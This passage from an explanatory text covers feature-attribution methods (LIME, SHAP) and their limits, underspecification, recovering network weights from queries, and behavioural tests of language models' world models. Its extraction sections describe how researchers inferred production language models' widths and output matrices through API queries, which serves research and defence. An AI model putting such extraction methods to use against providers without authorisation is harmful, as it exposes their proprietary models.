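3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original message.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few words, say ten, to the answers.

If f(z) is the program's answer to copy z and g(z) is the surrogate's, the fit minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

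where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The word weights in g are the explanation. For a photograph, the method greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test posts. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting", which comes from the header. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

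LIME's developers also tested it on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words it should find. On average, it recovered more than 90% of them. They acknowledged that it would do less well on some other models. No set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole image, and a weighted sum can't describe a model that is highly nonlinear even near the input. LIME's random deletions also add some uncertainty to its explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty.

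### Shapley values and missing features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their method, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in a set S are present. With M features in all, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

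φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when feature i joins, if the features join one at a time in random order.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no features present. A missing feature gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's value does not fall.

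The formula requires features to be absent, but a credit model needs a value for every feature. The investigator must therefore replace the missing values with either fixed *baseline* values or values from other applicants, and the choice affects the result.

Suppose a form records income twice, as an annual and a monthly figure, and half of all applicants have a high income. The model outputs 1 if the annual figure is high and 0 otherwise, and ignores the monthly figure. For an applicant with a high income, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two attributions must add up to the difference, ½.

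| Source of the missing figure | Annual income | Monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who match the known figure | ¼ | ¼ |
| All applicants | ½ | 0 |

Drawing values from matching applicants gives credit to monthly income, which the model never uses, because annual income can be worked out from it. Drawing from all applicants avoids this, but it requires querying the model about people with a high annual income and a low monthly one. No such people exist, so the model's answers may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

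Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it weights the copies in a particular way, giving the most weight to those with almost all or almost none of the features present. This version, Kernel SHAP, can estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

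### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender's model has two yes-or-no inputs, a steady job (x₁) and a deposit (x₂). One such model multiplies the inputs, and another averages them.

| Job, deposit | Product x₁·x₂ | Average (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

For an applicant with both features and a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature added in the product model changes nothing, and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each feature is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. In the averaging model, each feature always adds ½, so its Shapley value is also ½.

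The applicant might well care which model the lender uses, because losing the job would cut the score to zero in the product model but only to ½ in the averaging model. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) distinguish the two models. Calculating the Shapley values exactly requires both queries, but averaging their results into Shapley values discards the difference between the models. By contrast, no query could distinguish the filters in series from the filters in parallel.

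LIME can give the two models different numbers, but it too can give the same numbers to models that compute different things. If the four inputs have weights of ¼, ½, ½ and 1, in the order of the table, LIME gives each feature ⅔ in the product model and ½ in the averaging model. But it would also give each feature ⅔ in a model that computed ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ − 4/9. The surrogate would fit that model perfectly, whereas it is off by as much as 4/9 for the product model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits, which would reveal the difference.

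Another remedy is to report the joint effect, or *interaction*, of the two features:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This is 1 for the product and 0 for the average. However, 1,000 features have almost half a million pairs, and far more groups of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) can find the important interactions among more than 1,000 features from queries alone, but it takes tens of thousands of queries and can fail if more than a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer queries because it relies on a regularity in language models. When a large group of features has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. The features it selected influenced the output over 20% more than those selected by methods that score features separately.

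### Guessing the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to predict how a model's output would change may be no better than guessing. People often use attributions this way. For example, if income has a positive value, a refused applicant may conclude that earning more would raise the score.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties.

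Even when a model has only one feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how the score responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose a model uses only income, and gives 0.6 to an applicant earning £40,000 and 0.4 to the baseline income of £20,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, 0.2. This is true whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks at £35,000 and is already falling at £40,000. But a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second.

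The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models include ones that combine any given behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. For any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict, such as "the score will rise" or "the score will fall", the lowest probability of being right among the rising models and the lowest among the falling models add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves. The theorem also applies to whether a feature matters at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature.

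This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply if the user knows, for example, that the model is linear. Attributions might also be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and compared the effects with the attributions. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple measures of the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

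Querying the model directly works better. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, *n* random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five queries, and never produce a false positive. Checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries, because the number rises exponentially with the number of features.

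In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. They call an explanation informative only if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees known to be shallow. The limit on depth helps much as a limit on the number of states helps with Moore's machines. A provider could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that, without such additions, these methods are suitable for the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A dishonest provider can also make explanations of this kind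 deliberately misleading.

### Equally accurate models that use different cues

Suppose an engineer trains the income model twice, and one copy comes to rely on the annual figure and the other on the monthly figure. Both copies are right about every applicant in the data, and they disagree only if someone mistypes a figure.

A faithful ranking of the features must put the annual figure first for one copy and the monthly figure first for the other, so it changes when the engineer retrains the model. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one copy or leave the two figures tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and many models fit equally well, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties).

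In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how common the underlying problem is. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. They checked that the copies were about equally accurate, then gave them *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on.

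Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The researchers also made 100 copies of a language model that rated how similar two sentences were. Every copy's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, each copy rated how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at only 0.3 in some copies and at 0.7 in others. More accurate copies did not rely much more on gender, so the task did not require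 it.

Medical models had the same problem. Two copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from four types of camera in the training data, but not on images from a fifth type that was new to them.

A model can learn the wrong cues because of a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in those photographs, so the most accurate model had to use them. Underspecification is a different problem, in which a model that uses the right cues can be just as accurate as one that uses the wrong cues, and chance decides which the engineer gets. The right queries can tell these models apart, so they are not observationally equivalent, but the usual accuracy test does not include those queries.

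Later studies have had mixed results. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six copies of a speech-recognition model had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on another collection. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. However, models that agree on ordinary text may still disagree on unusual inputs, where D'Amour and colleagues found most of the variation.

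Copies of a network trained with different random seeds can have similar accuracy but different attributions. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All were highly accurate, but the attribution maps of different copies had an average correlation of only 0.52. A researcher who used one copy's map to learn which part of the heartbeat indicates a disease might have reached a different conclusion with another copy.

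### Finding faults and contesting decisions

An attribution can help an engineer find faults by suggesting something to check, even if it does not reveal a mechanism. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

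| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students saw the same photographs both times, so part of the change may come from seeing them again. But an engineer who suspects that the model relies on snow can easily test this by editing a husky into a snowy scene and querying the model again.

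In another experiment, people without expertise in machine learning chose between the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The original scored higher on the test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on the new websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the test posts would have picked the original, but people who saw explanations usually picked the version that worked better on the new websites.

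Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that experts can misjudge a model from its explanation. Suppose a model calculates how much ice cream is in a tub by subtracting the weight of the empty tub from the total weight. The empty tub's weight doesn't predict the contents by itself, because heavy tubs are no fuller than light ones, but an accurate model has to use it. SHAP and LIME assign importance to such features. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may correct for age, and a doctor who sees age in the explanation might wrongly reject the model.

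This objection is serious for anyone using attributions to learn about diseases, since a feature can matter to the model without being related to the disease. It is less serious for an engineer who only wants to know whether the output depends on age, because in this example it does. The engineer still has to find out why before calling that dependence a fault. Attributions may also highlight features for the wrong reasons. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from tests with watermarks and differences in lightness that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

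Explanations help people in some cases and not in others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants had to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw uninformative explanations did worse than those who saw none. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analysed several tasks and found large differences in how much explanations could add to what people already knew. It recommends measuring this before running a study.

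A person contesting a decision may also not need to know the model's mechanism. If an explanation for a refused loan lists missed payments, the applicant can check whether the record is correct. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge explanations against the requirements of European data-protection law. The experts considered SHAP partly suitable for contesting a decision, because it shows customers where to inquire further, but some found it confusing or potentially misleading. But advice on what to change to get the loan depends on the predictions that Bilodeau and colleagues found unreliable.

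### Attribution for language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An irrelevant word in the prompt may seem to matter only because two answers happened to differ. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees for Shapley values assume that the same input always produces the same output, and show that some ways of applying Shapley values to language models lose these guarantees.

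Many attribution methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which a customer may not see. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore adapts LIME to whole sentences of a prompt and measures how much the generated text deteriorates. Computation is another obstacle. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely used SHAP to study how language models classify data, largely because it requires so many runs.

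Removing words can create unrealistic inputs, as in the example of applicants with contradictory incomes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that replacing words with a blank marker is a valid test of their importance only if the model was trained on text with such blanks. Otherwise, the output may change because the text is unlike the training data rather than because the missing word mattered.

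Scores for comparing attribution methods can also mislead. A common test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and measures how little the model's output changes. If a method gives every word a high attribution, more of the text is kept, so the method can get a better score without ranking the words any better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by keeping the same expected amount of text for every method.

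There is evidence that attributions for language models are informative. *Shapley in Context* (2026) proves that Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy several conditions drawn from financial expertise, and recommends them for managing the risks of models that read financial text. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tested a version of SHAP on models that write code and scored the attributions for noise, where lower is better. For GPT-4.1 Nano, this version scored 0.025, compared with 0.163 for random attributions. Asking a language model which parts of the prompt mattered scored 0.014, which was not significantly different from SHAP. For three other models, SHAP did significantly better than asking a language model.

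## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

An attribution reduces a model's answers to a few numbers, which can be the same for models that work differently. The full set of answers can contain much more information, and for some artificial networks it determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and almost every weight.

### One unit

Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that a box contains a single unit of this kind and computes

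f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4).

An experimenter who enters 0, 1, 3 and 4 gets back 0, 0, 6 and 12. The last two answers lie on the line 6x − 12, which reaches zero at x = 2. If the experimenter knows that the box holds only one ReLU, these answers determine the whole function, which is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6.

A network's answers do not determine its weights. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) give the same answer for every x. The position of the bend fixes the threshold, and the change in slope fixes the product of the weights before and after the unit (2 × 3 = 1 × 6), but no query can determine the two weights separately.

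Every unit in a larger ReLU network has the same ambiguity, which includes the unit's *bias* (the constant in its input, −4 in the example) because it has to be rescaled along with the incoming weights. The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary, as in the circuits that Bagherian and colleagues studied.

Other kinds of unit have slightly different symmetries. Rescaling the weights of units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, would change the network's function. Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight attached to it leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A layer of ten such units has 10! orders and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion settings of the weights give the same function.

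All these settings describe essentially the same wiring. In a linear system, mixing the variables can add or remove connections, but each unit's nonlinear step normally prevents such mixing here.

### When the function determines the weights

In 1992, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering and sign changes are the only ambiguities in the weights of a tanh network with one *hidden layer*, a layer between the input and the output. The network must be minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This excludes, for example, networks with duplicate units. If two units both compute tanh(x + 1), outgoing weights of 1 and 4 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 3, so only their sum, 5, can be recovered from the answers.

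Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. They assumed that:

- no weight is zero;
- the biases in a layer are not zero and differ in absolute value;
- the ratio of two weights leading out of the same unit is not a simple fraction.

Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions with probability 1. A network with missing connections violates them, because a missing connection has a weight of zero. Its answers might still determine its weights, since the conditions are stricter than necessary.

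The proof treats the output as a function of a complex number t. A first-layer unit that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2), with weight w and bias θ, becomes infinite at points called poles, which form an evenly spaced column in the complex plane. The gap between neighbouring poles is 2π/|w| and the column crosses the real axis at −θ/w, so the poles determine the weight and the bias, except that both signs could be flipped together. The poles of units in each later layer cluster around the poles of units in the layer before. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the pattern at each level gives the weights.

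Fefferman (1994) published the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The proof guarantees that the solution is unique but gives no practical way to find it, because it requires the exact output for every possible input. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proved that, under weak assumptions, input-output measurements also identify the weights of networks with feedback.

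ReLU networks can have further ambiguities, because a connection may be active only when it cannot affect the output. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(A + wB), where A = ReLU(1 − x) and B = ReLU(x − 2). A is positive only when x is below 1, and B only when x is above 2. If w is negative, the unit outputs zero whenever B is positive, so w = −1 and w = −50 give the same output for every x.

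Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which reordering and rescaling are the only ambiguities. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings without further ambiguities. They also construct a region where further ambiguities remain even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. The smallest ReLU network may therefore not be unique even after reordering and rescaling, unlike Moore's smallest machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

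### Bends, boundaries and layers

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the bends into a method for recovering a network without knowing its architecture in advance. A small network with inputs x and y shows the idea. Its units are

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(y), C = ReLU(A + 2B − 2),

and its output is A + B + C. Each unit has a *boundary*, the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. The output is linear in between and bends at the boundaries.

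To find the bends in the network's output, the experimenter moves along a straight line through the inputs and compares the output's slope between successive points. Where the slope changes, the experimenter tests more closely spaced points to locate the bend. Along the line y = ½, the slope changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and from 1 to 2 at x = 1.

**Tracing the boundaries.** The experimenter finds more bends near each of these points to see which way the boundary runs. The first bend lies on the line x = 0 and the second on the line x + 2y = 2. The experimenter then checks whether each line is still a boundary far from these points. The line x = 0 is, so it belongs to a first-layer unit. The line x + 2y = 2 is a boundary only between (0, 1) and (2, 0). The boundary continues along y = 1 to the left of x = 0, and along x = 2 below y = 0.

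**Assigning units to layers.** A boundary bends only where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. C's boundary bends where it crosses those of A and B, so C is in a later layer. The boundaries of A and B cross without bending, so A and B are in the same layer.

The bends also give the weights. Where A and B are both on, C's boundary is x + 2y = 2, so the weight from B to C is twice the weight from A. To the left of x = 0, the boundary no longer depends on x, which shows that A is off there.

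With more inputs, the lines become flat surfaces, but the reasoning is the same. Rolnick and Körding proved that the method works for almost all fully connected ReLU networks in which the boundaries of every two connected units cross, provided the output follows a different linear rule in each region. The method resembles L*, which also uses queries to work out a machine's structure.

In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers. They also recovered the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. The recovered weights were extremely accurate, although the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. Most of the layers had only about ten units.

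### How large the networks can be

Later researchers borrowed techniques from code-breaking, because many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate linear and nonlinear steps. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries in 2020. Their method's running time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reported a faster method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment recovered only the signs of the weights and assumed their absolute values were already known.

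Liu and colleagues used only queries to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. The copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. The researchers knew the architecture, could enter any input and received unrounded answers in 64-bit precision.

Less informative answers can also be enough. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) used a classifier's probabilities. It trained networks larger than the target to imitate it, then grouped their units to find the ones that corresponded to the target's, and recovered a network with three hidden layers of 30 units. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used only the most likely class. In networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, it recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on.

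A ReLU that never switches off causes a different problem, because it only adds up its inputs and so produces no bend. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that switching some units with random inputs is practically impossible, since the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's depth.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that a copy can agree with a classifier on a test set without having the same weights. Some stages of the paper's method used information that queries do not provide, such as the activity of hidden units, so it calls its experiments "assisted extraction".

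### A language model's width

These methods are far from working on language models. The inputs to a language model are words or word fragments, which an experimenter cannot vary by tiny amounts. Language models also have far more parameters and contain components the methods can't handle, such as attention. Their outputs can still reveal one fact about their internals.

For each prompt, a language model computes a *hidden vector* h, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's *width*. It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every word or fragment in its vocabulary:

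s = Wh.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. In the LLaMA models, for example, d is between 4,096 and 8,192, but there are 32,000 scores. The scores therefore can't vary independently.

Suppose the width is 2, the vocabulary has four words, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
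| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The third set of scores is twice the first minus the second. Any other prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two sets, so an observer who sees only the scores can infer that two numbers are enough to produce each set.

The score vectors from many prompts form the columns of a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The *rank* of Q is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. It cannot exceed d, and it equals d if W and H both have rank d. Rounding errors add extra dimensions, but these are normally much smaller than the real ones.

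Two groups published this result at about the same time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed both figures. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Carlini and colleagues also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but withheld the figure at OpenAI's request.

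The rank is the number of dimensions that a model's hidden vectors effectively occupy, which may be fewer than its designers provided. For GPT-2 Small, Carlini and colleagues found a rank of 757 instead of the official 768.

They also recovered the matrix W for ada and babbage, but only up to an unknown factor. For any invertible matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h),

so a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would give the same scores. This is Kalman's change of state variables again. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, where nonlinear steps intervene.

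After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the measurement or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes slightly altering the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the width. A provider could also make a model look wider than it is by adding random dimensions with very small effects. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making it look 1,024 dimensions wide. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers might prefer to leave the scores accessible, because customers could use them to check which model they are getting and to detect unannounced updates.

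### Why this does not carry over to brains

The uniqueness theorems compare only networks of the same kind. A computer that stored the linear rule for every region in a table would give the same answers as a ReLU network without containing any ReLUs. Rolnick and Körding did not need to know the number of layers, but they had to know that the box held a fully connected ReLU network without feedback. Neuroscientists have no comparably complete description of a brain circuit. Its neurons differ in how they respond to their inputs, and the circuit usually has feedback.

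Neurons also give noisy answers. In the one-unit example, f(1.99) − 2f(2) + f(2.01) equals 0.06 because of the bend and would be zero without it. If every answer contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the experimenter would have to repeat each of the three queries about 1,700 times just to reduce the typical error to 0.06. Locating the bend ten times more precisely would take 100 times as many repeats. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to a network's outputs defeats their method.

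An experimenter can't query a living neuron as often as an artificial network. Many neurons also receive their input from other neurons, so the experimenter can't set it freely.

Rolnick and Körding still hope the approach will help neuroscientists, who can often record a complex cell in the visual cortex but not the cells that feed it. They cite a 1981 experiment that pushed neurons past their thresholds one at a time. But the approach works best when much is already known about the circuit, as in the retina, where Bagherian and colleagues relied on anatomy and the signs of the connections.

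### Same picture, different insides

Someone who recovers all of a network's weights can see inside it but may still not understand how it works. Weights organised in very different ways can also produce the same visible behaviour.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every pixel position. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

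One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 candidates. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture and new random weights, then used a standard training method to make it draw the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but they differ internally.

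| | Picbreeder network | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-right symmetry | Appears in early layers | Appears only in the final layer |
| Hidden units | Some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth | A patchwork with little resemblance to a skull |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often a meaningful change, such as a taller mouth or a wink | A distorted skull |

The trained network's units might have looked disorganised only because Kumar and colleagues examined them one at a time, when the meaningful features were combinations of units. The researchers therefore also examined combinations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull kept changing in meaningful ways.

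These networks do not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which require exactly equal outputs for every input. The two skulls match closely but not exactly, and only at the pixels. The Picbreeder network also mixes several types of unit that the theorems do not cover. But real data are never exact either, so even very close agreement between a network and its copy is weak evidence that they are organised in the same way.

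The skull networks also differ from the underspecified models in the previous section, which gave different answers on untested inputs. Every pixel of the skull has been tested, and the difference between the networks appears only when someone inspects their units or changes their weights. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are similarly disorganised and that this makes them worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar material, but networks that each draw a single picture are only weak evidence for that.

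## Behavioural tests of language models

Most people outside the company that built a large language model see little besides its answers, and nobody can yet recover all of the model's weights from those. Many researchers therefore study language models much as psychologists study people, with the prompt as the stimulus and the answer as the response. They can start a new conversation for each trial, so nothing carries over from the last, and can change a single word between trials.

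### From an answer to an ability

Psychologists test young children with stories like this one. Ann puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a box. Where will Ann look for her keys? A child who answers "in the drawer" seems to understand that Ann can believe something false. A language model that gives the same answer may have a general way of working out what people believe. It may instead have learned from the many versions of this story in its training text that the first hiding place is the right answer.

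To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs a prompt on which their predictions differ. Suppose Ann now watches Ben through a window. A model that keeps track of what Ann has seen should answer "in the box", while a model that repeats the familiar ending should still answer "in the drawer". One right answer could be luck, so the experimenter would also vary the objects and the ways Ann might find out. Success on many new versions rules out memory of particular stories, but not a mixture of remembered examples and rough rules, which takes far less storage than Block's complete table of conversations.

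Failures are ambiguous too. Many people who can multiply 47 by 68 on paper can't do it in their heads, and a language model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out the steps. It may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. An experimenter who suspects that a model lacks an ability should therefore vary the parts of the test unrelated to that ability. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have it but not use it under any of the conditions tried.

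Claims about a language model's beliefs, goals or world model go beyond describing its answers, because they concern why it gives them. A *world model* is an internal representation of how part of the world is arranged or behaves, such as a street map or the rules of a game, that a system uses to make predictions. Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a system has a world model, just as Centaur's success at predicting human choices did not show that it had a human-like memory. The clearest tests use small transformers on artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows the correct world model.

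### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the transformers received only the routes, written as text. Each route listed the starting point, the destination and the compass directions between them, and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third on random walks.

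All three models seemed excellent. The turn each rated most likely was almost always legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

A model can predict legal moves without a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move from more than 99% of positions, because the columns are seldom full. Two positions may differ only in what becomes legal many moves later, so a good test has to use sequences of moves, much as Moore used sequences of inputs to distinguish the states of his machines.

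Vafa and colleagues devised two tests. They counted a model as accepting a series of turns if it gave each turn a probability above 1%.

- The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same turns are legal after both, so the model passes if it accepts the same turns after both.
- The *distinction* test takes two routes that lead to different situations. It finds the shortest series of turns that are legal after the first route but not after the second, and measures how many of them the model accepts only after the first.

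They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checking whether it could still complete a legal route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Legal routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 75% of turns replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
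| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The researchers then tried to draw a map on which all of the random-walk model's routes would be legal. The map needed streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate as the model's produced a map much closer to the real one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

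Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 21% on this test, which is called compression.

### A map inside the model

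Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's internal activity over rides that passed through it. Comparing the activity on a new ride with these averages identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

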